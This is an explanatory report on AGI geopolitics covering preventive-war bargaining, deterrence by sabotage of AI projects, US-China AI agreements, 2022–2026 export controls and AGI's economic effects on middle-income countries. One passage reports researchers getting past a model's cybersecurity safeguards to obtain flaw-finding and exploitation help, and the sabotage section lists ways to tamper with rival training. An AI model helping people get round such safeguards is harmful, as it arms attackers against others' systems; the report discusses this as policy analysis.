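War destroys things that both sides want, so there should usually be a peaceful deal that both prefer. The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why they may fight anyway. A country that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to show restraint later, and its declining rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

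Suppose countries A and B dispute something worth 100, of which 10 comes this year and 90 in later years. War would settle the dispute permanently, but each side would lose 10 by fighting. Today A would win with 60 percent probability, so it expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a war, and B expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Both would be better off splitting the prize 60 to 40.

Now suppose B will have AGI next year, and A's chance of winning a war will drop to 20 percent. B could then expect 0.8 × 90 − 10 = 62 from a war over the remaining 90. It would accept no less than that in a deal, which leaves A at most 28. Even if B gave up all of this year's 10, A would end up with at most 38. That is less than the 50 A can expect from attacking now, so A attacks. B would be willing to promise A 60 to avoid this, but it would gain by breaking the promise next year, and no court could enforce it.

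Small changes to the example can prevent the war:

| Situation | A's result from war now | Most A can get peacefully |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 | 38 |
| A's later chance of winning falls only to 40% | 50 | 56 |
| War costs each side 40 instead of 10 | 20 | 68 |
| B has only a 50% chance of getting AGI | 50 | 56 |

In the last row, A can get at most 38 if B succeeds and 74 if B fails, an average of 56. Attacking makes sense only if A thinks B's chance of success is above two-thirds. A preventive war therefore requires a large shift in power, a fairly confident prediction of that shift, and losses that the attacker can bear. The losses from a war are the main reason to expect peace between nuclear powers.

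History offers some reassurance about open war. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened. Sabotage has been more common, presumably because it costs less. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. However, the United States and China could each retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Germany and Iran did not have.

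### Weakening nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence works only if enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to strike back. Suppose a country has 200 warheads and an attacker could destroy half of them. The other 100 could ruin the attacker's cities, so the attack would be suicidal. If AI helped the attacker find and destroy 95 percent, only 10 would survive. A missile defence that stopped 80 percent of those would let two through.

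Hendrycks and colleagues think AI might help a country defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent by locating submarines and mobile launchers, improving missile defences or confusing the rival with elaborate deceptions. These are predictions, and the threatened country could respond with decoys or more warheads. It could also prepare to launch at the first warning of an attack, which would increase the danger of a war by mistake.

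Faster technological change could also leave leaders less time to think. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines 20th-century history running ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

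### Taiwan's chip factories

China claims Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made, as its territory. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Chinese President Xi Jinping warned of a possible conflict with the United States if the two countries mishandled the issue, the Georgian news site Commersant reported. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, describes the warning as largely consistent with earlier Chinese statements. China's claim is also decades older than the AI boom, so competition over AI is at most an additional cause of tension.

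Still, AI changes what the United States and China could each lose in a war over Taiwan. Suppose the United States gets 100 units of new AI chips a year, 90 of them from Taiwan, while China gets 30, only 5 of them from Taiwan because of American restrictions. If a war stopped Taiwanese production, the United States would be left with 10 units a year and China with 25. A country that had fallen behind in AI might see that as an advantage. But the advantage would take time to matter, because chips already in data centres would keep working. A war would also do enormous damage to China's other trade.

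Hendrycks and his co-authors want the United States to make more advanced chips at home, so that a crisis over Taiwan would do less harm to the American AI industry. But if the United States needed Taiwan less, it might also be less willing to defend the island, and China might realize this.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* is best known for the idea of "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a country that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious responses:

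1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly tamper with it, for example so that a model performs badly after months of training.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles destroy the data centre or its power plant.
5. The attacker threatens other targets or widens the conflict.

Hendrycks and his co-authors believe this already describes relations between the AI superpowers, because large data centres are hard to protect. No defence can currently stop a hypersonic missile aimed at a building above ground. Building underground could take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage the site. For the same reason, they oppose a US congressional commission's proposal for a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. Satellites would spot the site, and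 China would be unlikely to wait for the project to succeed.

To keep such a standoff stable, they recommend building data centres far from cities, agreeing on which actions are more serious than others, and allowing inspections. An AI inspector might examine a rival's code and report only whether it complied with the rules, without revealing secrets. They intend the standoff to be temporary, to give countries time to agree on safer ways of developing AI.

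*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that each side would need to see what the other was doing and be able to sabotage it. Detection is one difficulty, because better software can emerge in a data centre that looks the same as before. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could estimate only roughly how much AI progress there had sped up, and a foreign intelligence service would probably be less certain.

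It is also unclear when a country should act, because AI takes over research gradually, without an event as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion. A government that set its threshold too low would be attacking ordinary products, and one that set it too high might act too late. A successful attack might also delay a project by only a few months, which is a much weaker deterrent than the destruction of a country.

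*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, whereas racing speeds them up, but warns that sabotage could escalate into military conflict. Seemingly defensive measures could also make war more likely. If AI-assisted security made data centres very hard to hack or infiltrate, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

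### Why a decisive race may not happen

All of this assumes that being first would bring a large and lasting advantage. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform economies, even if the technology improves quickly, because organisations are slow to change how they work. Jeffrey Ding's history of earlier industrial revolutions supports their argument. Armies also need time to buy equipment, train people and work out how to use what they have. If adoption is this slow, a rival's six-month head start would shift power only slightly, and a country that fell behind would have little reason to attack.

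The argument is more convincing for economic power than for cyberweapons, because a few specialists could use a powerful hacking system without the rest of the country adopting anything.

Uncertainty can also restrain governments. In the bargaining example, A preferred to wait when B had only an even chance of getting AGI. But uncertain leaders may overestimate a rival, which is why Mitre and Predd worry about misjudgements.

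The United States and China would both lose a great deal of trade in a war, which gives them a reason to avoid one. But extensive trade between Britain and Germany did not prevent the First World War. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade encourages peace mainly when countries expect it to continue. Japan attacked the United States in December 1941, a few months after losing access to American oil. If Copeland is right, limits on chip sales could weaken this reason for restraint, particularly as China learns to do without American chips. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy, because it was trying to develop its own.

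### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The two governments had discussed military AI before. In September 2024, China declined to sign a non-binding declaration on human control of nuclear weapons at a conference in Seoul, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Two months later, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this agreement in their written summaries of the meeting, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported.

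When President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

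Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still used the term "AI".

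Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out "major military actions" on its own. A drone that chose its own target might violate the first standard but not the second. Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement from the talks. In its account, China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

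A communication channel could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but only if the other country answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Human control could reduce the risk of a war that no leader intended, but neither measure limits how fast either country develops AI or makes a promise of future restraint more believable. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

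### How the rivalry reaches middle-income countries

Middle-income countries have little influence over these talks, but the rivalry already affects some of them. Mobile networks provide the clearest example of pressure to choose a supplier. In 2020 the United States offered Brazil financing to buy 5G equipment from competitors of the Chinese company Huawei. Brazil still let its mobile operators use Huawei equipment, though it set stricter rules for a separate government network. A large middle-income country could resist the pressure, at least for a technology that China was willing to sell.

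AI could bring stronger pressure, because users depend on their supplier every day. UDLAP Observatorio Global's *How U.S.-Chinese Competition Could Leave Most Countries Behind* summarises an argument by Winter-Levy and Leicht that countries such as India, France and Britain may come to depend on American or Chinese AI. They could side with one power to secure access, play the two against each other or spend heavily on their own systems. This is a prediction, and for now a business in São Paulo can use both American and Chinese models. Countries that rent out computing power may have to choose between the two powers sooner, since the new American restrictions also cover data centres abroad.

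If the two powers adopted different technical standards, exporters would have to meet both to sell in both markets. Suppose complying with each set of rules costs $2 million for a medical AI product. The total of $4 million would be 2 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $200 million, but 40 percent for one that earns $10 million. Many smaller firms would have to give up one market. For AI, this is still mostly a prediction.

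Disrupted trade has already done harm. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, during a tariff dispute with the United States. That June, Reuters reported that the Indian carmaker Maruti Suzuki had cut near-term production plans for its first electric car by two-thirds because of the shortage. China later agreed to remove the controls and to stop retaliating against American chip companies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). Although AI was not the main cause, the dispute shows how quickly a quarrel between the two powers can disrupt production in a third country. Viet Nam and Mexico, however, have gained from the rivalry, winning orders that companies moved out of China after the United States raised tariffs in 2018.

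Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about 10 percent of world output. Factories in Malaysia and Mexico that assemble electronics would run short of chips, and countries that import fuel and food would probably pay more for shipping, as many already do because of the war in the Middle East. If an American or Chinese company trained its most advanced models in a rented data centre in Malaysia or Brazil, the data centre could also become a target for sabotage, even though the host country was not competing to build AGI.

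## Government limits on chips and models, 2022 to 2026

Export controls limit which foreigners may receive a product or technology. Since 2022 the United States has used them to keep its best AI chips from China, and in June 2026 it briefly applied them to two AI models. China drafted its own AI controls that October. Middle-income countries other than China have seldom been the main target, but some now need American permission to buy advanced chips.

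### Chips for China, then for everyone

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. The rule covered chips that exceeded one threshold for computing speed and another for how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the main American supplier, soon offered a version that exchanged data slowly enough to be sold there without a licence. A year later the department changed the thresholds to cover that version too. It also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries to keep chips from reaching China through them. These included Viet Nam, Egypt and Pakistan, but not India, Brazil or Indonesia.

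In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced a worldwide framework that put countries into three groups. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes a licence requirement for every destination, due to start on May 15, with an allocation of computing power for each country.

| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18 countries, including Japan, Germany, Canada and South Korea | No national limit |
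| Most other countries | India, Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria, but also Singapore, Poland and Israel | About 50,000 chips per country from 2025 to 2027, with exceptions |
| Countries under a US arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran and others | Almost none |

All 18 close allies were high-income, so even the friendliest middle-income country was in the second group. The framework expressed each allocation as "total processing performance":

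performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H100 chip carries out about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a performance rating of about 15,800 (990 × 16). Each country in the second group could import chips with a combined rating of 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s. The limit was the same whatever a country's population, so India would have had one chip for every 29,000 people and Bolivia one for every 250.

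Countries could exceed the limit in several ways. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards it, and a government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double it. American cloud companies could also get approval to put chips in these countries without counting them towards the limit. A large middle-income country could therefore have obtained much more computing power, most easily by letting an American company own the chips.

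The framework was also the first attempt to control models. It required a licence to export the weights (the internal numerical values) of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. The requirement applied to copies of the model, so a customer in São Paulo could still have used an American chatbot over the internet.

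The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It objected, among other things, that the framework offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The administration negotiated chip sales with individual governments, such as those of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, instead of setting new worldwide limits.

In November 2026, the Commerce Department singled out five countries. American officials had become concerned about Chinese companies renting chips abroad, because the existing rules covered shipping chips to China but not using them remotely. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that sells computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia. Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting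 Nvidia chips to China.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes new licence requirements for advanced American chips. A data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if it provides significant computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Brazil and Singapore also need a licence, because American officials see a high risk of diversion there. All but Singapore are middle-income countries, with a combined population of about 600 million.

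Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt from the second requirement, though the exporter has to report the sale. Suppose Microsoft and an Indonesian company each want to build a data centre in Jakarta for local customers. Microsoft can order its chips straight away, while the Indonesian company has to wait for a licence that it may not get. The exemption makes some sense as a precaution against smuggling, because American companies have more to fear from American courts. But it also makes it harder for these countries to own the data centres on their territory.

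### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

The first important limit on access to a model in 2026 came from a company. In April, Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations, mostly American companies, so that they could repair their own software before attackers had similar tools. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

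Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had access to Anthropic's Mythos in April. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that month that British banks would follow. But in early June, the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* reported that the institute had until recently been the only known user outside the United States. Either the banks' access was delayed or they did not disclose it.

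On June 2 Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The Financial Times named 14 of the countries, and India was the only middle-income one. The others were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and seven members of the European Union. The new users included Samsung, NATO and Swift, which carries payment messages between banks.

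According to Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India, adds 15 other countries* (2026), the Indian users were to include Infosys, TCS and CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team. Asia Insurance Post's *Govt agencies, private companies among Indian entities given access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reported a few days later that Indian agencies and companies had gained access. They still had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could use the model.

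Countries outside the program benefited indirectly. If Swift repairs a flaw in its network, banks in Brazil and Nigeria are safer too. But nobody in the program had a reason to check software that only Brazilians or Nigerians use.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two newer models that were the same underneath. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that passed most cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for Glasswing partners.

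Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models remained available, and some Glasswing members kept Mythos Preview, according to National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access*. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known American export control on a specific frontier model.

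The government acted because it had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software flaws and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Officials feared that foreign hackers could do the same.

Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws in the company's tests. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so withdrawing a model over one narrow failure would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a clear process set out in law.

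Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in minimising the problem. The government has published little to compare it with. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and did not need to, because the Commerce Department had used a private letter to one company. Some critics saw the order as punishment for Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon over military uses of AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous its models were.

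The government relaxed the controls in two steps, and foreign users of Mythos 5 came last.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Access outside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models | Fable 5 for the general public |
| June 12 | Government bars foreign nationals | Neither model |
| June 26 | Government lets over 100 trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 | Neither model |
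| June 30 | Government lifts the controls | Neither model until the next day |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide | Fable 5, but not yet Mythos 5 for foreign partners |

In return, Anthropic promised to find and fix security problems itself, work on standards for later models and alert officials to malicious use, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but stopped more harmless requests. OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners after officials asked it to. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported that OpenAI planned a broader release within weeks.

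Accounts differ on whether the government ended its controls on Mythos 5. Anthropic announced that the government had lifted them for both models, but said it was still working with officials to restore access for foreign partners. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reported in July that Washington had kept its restrictions on Mythos 5. Under either account, an Indian agency waiting to use the model would still have lacked access.

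### Reactions abroad

The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, met in France a few days after the directive. Britain asked for an exemption and the United States refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron warned that France would not buy models that a foreign government could switch off overnight. The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* reported that American officials and other delegations discussed giving "trusted partners" wider access.

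India, which attended as a guest, gave the most prominent response from a middle-income country. Prime Minister Narendra Modi argued that access to advanced models should be broad because no country is safe online unless all are. According to the text of his speech on the government site PMIndia, he asked specifically that democratic nations have access so that they can protect essential systems. Modi also wanted the benefits of AI to reach all of the Global South, but a rule based on democracy would help India and Brazil more than Viet Nam.

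Indian officials received American assurances of continued access, according to the OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026), but did not rely on them. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, said the ministry had begun testing important software with other models, which he described as 60 to 70 percent as capable as Mythos without explaining how the ministry measured this. PSU Watch's *US AI export controls wake up call for India to be self-reliant* reported that a member of the government's planning body had called for technological self-reliance.

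Businesses reacted too. Gupta found that Indian companies were increasingly considering Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen. Companies that switch may not switch back when access is restored, because they would have to test their systems and retrain staff again. American suppliers can therefore lose customers for much longer than a short ban lasts.

### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that concern models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or research papers is exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. China's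 commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export, and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says that, until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

For a middle-income country, the exemptions matter more than the number 23. An Indian bank that has already downloaded a Chinese open-weight model can keep using it. A Chinese company might need a licence to install a restricted model in a Brazilian data centre, but it could serve customers there from China without one. The draft would thus still allow remote access from China, which is the easiest kind to cut off later. Its effect on future open-weight models depends on how often officials grant the simplified licences.

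### How much protection open-weight models give

Countries that lose access to closed models can fall back on open-weight ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best of these, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale in early December 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

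A three-month lag matters little for translation or bookkeeping, because last quarter's model does these jobs almost as well as the newest one. It could matter more for a government defending its networks against attackers with newer models. Estimates of the lag leave out models that companies have not put on sale, so the lag behind the best existing AI is longer.

Running a large model also takes a good deal of hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes of memory. Common AI chips hold 80 gigabytes each, so the model needs at least seven of them. In practice it usually runs on a server with eight or more, which a ministry or a bank can afford.

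Serving a whole population is harder. Suppose 50 million people each receive 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per day, and demand at busy times is twice the average. The country would need to produce about 5.8 million tokens a second. If each eight-chip server produced 5,000 tokens a second, that would take about 1,160 servers, or 9,300 chips in total. That is less than a fifth of what the January 2025 framework would have allowed the country. But AI agents use far more tokens than chatbots do. If use per person rose tenfold, the country would need about 93,000 chips, well over the limit.

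Open-weight models protect a country much better against losing access to models than against losing access to chips. A Brazilian company can download the Chinese model Kimi today but may need an American licence for the processors to run it on. Chips it already owns will keep working but will gradually become too slow for newer models. The country also needs engineers to adapt the model and check it for hidden weaknesses, and it depends on Chinese companies continuing to release their best models.

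### Security against the cost to third countries

Limits on a powerful hacking model give defenders time to repair software before attackers get something similar. Epoch AI's estimate implies that defenders gain about half a year. Anthropic made a similar guess in June, that many rivals would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. This time can be valuable because checking and repairing the flaws that AI finds is now the slowest part of the work. This argument supports a staged release such as Project Glasswing better than a ban on use by all foreigners, which also stops foreign defenders from using the time.

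Third countries get only part of the benefit. Suppose 80 percent of the flaws in a Brazilian hospital's computers are in software used worldwide, which Glasswing partners repair, and 20 percent are in programs written in Brazil. When attackers obtain a similar model, they can still find the flaws in the Brazilian programs. The hospital would be safer if its own engineers also had access to the model.

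The case for the June directive looks weak in hindsight if, as Anthropic reported, a Chinese model could find the same flaws. Officials may not have known this on June 12, though, and a short suspension can be a reasonable precaution while they find out. The suspension lasted 19 days, and customers could still use older models, so the direct harm was probably small.

The evidence on chip controls is less clear. An open-weight lag of only three months suggests that the controls have not kept China far behind in AI models, but nobody knows how large the gap would be without them. Supporters can also argue that rented chips undermined the controls, which is why the November 2026 rule covers data centres abroad. RAND's simulations suggest that denial works best when it begins early, but they do not cover the harm to other countries, such as delayed projects and lost Chinese customers in Malaysia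 and Indonesia. But if the United States had let chips flow freely through those two countries, its controls on China would have had little effect.

A future ban could hurt middle-income countries more if it applied only to foreigners. If a programming job takes 100 hours, an American firm charging $60 an hour would bill $6,000 and an Indian firm charging $25 would bill $2,500. If AI cuts the hours by 70 percent for both, the American firm charges $1,800 and the Indian one $750. If only the American firm has the AI, the Indian firm still has to charge $2,500 and loses the order. Leaving aside the price of the AI, the American firm is cheaper whenever the AI saves more than 58 percent of the work. In June, American and Indian programmers both lost access to Fable 5 because Anthropic could not tell them apart. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to find out which of their users are foreign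 nationals, which would make a selective ban easier to enforce.

Unpredictable limits also make it hard for companies to plan. The January 2025 framework ranked India low, but an Indian company could have read its limits and planned around them. It could not have planned for a private letter sent to a company in San Francisco on a Friday afternoon. The Indian lawyer Nikhil Narendran, quoted by Gupta, wants India to ask for the same treatment as American allies, or at least for published criteria. Jaspreet Bindra, an Indian AI consultant, fears that case-by-case approval will turn access to AI into a bargaining tool. A government that has to request access to each new model may find it hard to refuse what Washington wants on trade or defence, even if Washington never denies a request.

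## What AGI would mean for countries that do not build it, 2024 to 2026

Most countries will not build AGI, so its effect on them would depend on what they can buy from the builders and what they can still sell. Even with full access to the best AI models, they could end up much richer, much further behind, or both. No country has experienced AGI, so research on this question consists of theoretical models and arguments.

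### The hopeful case

The best-known hopeful account is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. In it, Amodei guesses what poorer countries might gain in the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" (a term close in meaning to AGI) arrives.

Amodei is most confident about health, and thinks roughly half of AI's medical benefits could reach even the poorest countries in that time. Some of these benefits would depend little on local clinics. A single-dose malaria vaccine is easier to distribute than drugs that people need each time they fall ill, and releasing modified mosquitoes could suppress a disease while requiring only a few central decisions. People in poorer countries might become healthier than people in rich countries are today, even if people in rich countries were healthier still by then.

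Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20 percent a year. Half of this growth would come from better, AI-advised economic policy and half from new technology spreading through markets, as mobile phones did in Africa. Amodei says this would raise sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 per person to China's current level in 5 to 10 years, and lift much of the rest of the developing world above the current American level of about $75,000.

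The arithmetic supports only part of this. Ten years of 20 percent growth multiplies an economy by 6.2, which would take sub-Saharan Africa to about $12,400 per person, close to China's level. After five years, the region would reach only $5,000, and population growth would lower both figures. India, at about $2,700 per person, would reach $17,000 in ten years. Only countries that start at about $12,000 or more would reach $75,000, and most middle-income countries start below that.

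Amodei describes the scenario as a goal, not the default outcome. Corruption and weak institutions could slow growth even with good advice, and automation could make development harder for countries that have not yet industrialised. Amodei also has a commercial interest in AI's success. The health argument is more convincing than the growth argument, because a vaccine can work in a badly governed country. A country could therefore gain many years of life expectancy from AGI while its income fell further behind.

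The World Bank's growth scenarios are far more modest. *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) assumes that global productivity would grow by 0.8 percent a year without AI, then adds three different AI effects for 2026 to 2039. The last column below shows these effects compounded over those 14 years.

| Scenario | Productivity growth, % a year | World output in 2039, compared with no AI effect |
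|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of published estimates | 1.4 | 9% higher |
| Optimistic | 1.8 | 15% higher |
| Transformative | 2.7 | 30% higher |

The transformative scenario assumes productivity will grow as fast as it did in its best ten years on record, which would make the 2030s the best decade for the world economy since the 1970s. That still falls far short of AGI as Amodei imagines it. Growth of 20 percent a year would multiply output by almost 13 over the same period.

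These scenarios cannot show whether poorer countries would catch up, because they apply the same productivity assumptions to rich and poor countries. The Bank calls this "especially optimistic" for developing economies. The calculation also leaves out the speed of adoption, the cost of the investment and what happens to workers who lose their jobs.

The World Bank modelled adoption separately. In its baseline, the share of people using AI in low- and middle-income countries rises more than tenfold by 2035, but the gap with high-income countries widens from 24 to 46 percentage points. The Bank considers it highly probable that AI will increase inequality between countries. It expects many countries to lose ground in relative but not absolute terms, because even its worst-case estimates have developing economies growing faster than they did in the early 2020s.

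### What happens to wages

Both of these accounts assume that people in poorer countries will go on earning a living from work. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, examined what happens to wages as machines learn to do more of it. They divide all work into small tasks, some much harder to automate than others, and assume that the economy needs every kind. When machines take over some tasks, workers can concentrate on the rest. Their work becomes the bottleneck, and wages rise. But if automation goes on, too many workers crowd into too few tasks. In simplified form, workers remain scarce as long as

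machines ÷ share of tasks automated > workers ÷ share of tasks left

Once this no longer holds, some workers have to compete with machines at tasks both can do, and a worker earns only what a machine earns. The table shows the model's results for a hypothetical economy with nine machines per worker, each doing as much as one worker on any automated task. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, meaning that more of one task is a poor replacement for another.

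| Share of tasks automated | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% or more | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |

Adding machines can raise wages, but only while some tasks still need people. At 90 percent automation, doubling the number of machines raises the wage from 1.0 to 3.3. At full automation, the same doubling raises output to 19 but leaves the wage at 1.0. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital.

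The model covers one economy, but it suggests that workers would stop being scarce sooner in poorer countries, which have fewer machines per worker. With three machines per worker instead of nine, this happens when 75 percent of tasks are automated rather than 90 percent. Foreign capital could delay this if investors still had a reason to invest there.

Korinek and Suh simulated four futures. If some tasks always remain too hard to automate, wages can rise forever. If machines can do every task within 20 years, or within 5, growth is up to ten times as fast as in the first case, but wages collapse. In the fourth, AI quickly automates a large part of the economy, such as office work, and then progress slows. Wages collapse and later recover as investment catches up. This case might be the most relevant to the Philippines or India, where the recovery would depend on whether the new investment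 went there or elsewhere.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a milder conclusion about wages. AGI makes it possible to do any job with enough compute, but compute has other uses, so it is still worth paying a person whose work saves some. If it takes $30 of compute to do a translator's daily work, the translator can earn up to $30 a day. If a better program needs only $10 of compute, the ceiling falls to $10. Some jobs, such as crafts or hospitality, may stay human because economic growth does not depend on them, but the same ceiling applies to their wages.

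Total output then depends on a simple sum:

output = value of a unit of compute × (compute available + compute it would take to replace all workers)

Suppose replacing every worker would take 100 units of compute. If the economy has 100 units, workers receive half of all income. If it has 9,900, they receive 1 percent, although their wages have not changed. Fortune reported that Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, expects average wages to be higher than before AGI if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. But land and minerals are scarce too, and Korinek and Suh find that such limits can hold back growth and make the fall in wages worse.

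The two papers disagree less than they seem to. In the table above, full automation returns the wage to its level before any automation, which is less than a quarter of its peak. Whether people lose therefore depends on the wage they start from. Neither paper predicts that workers will keep a large share of income once machines are plentiful and can do everything.

### Why income would follow ownership

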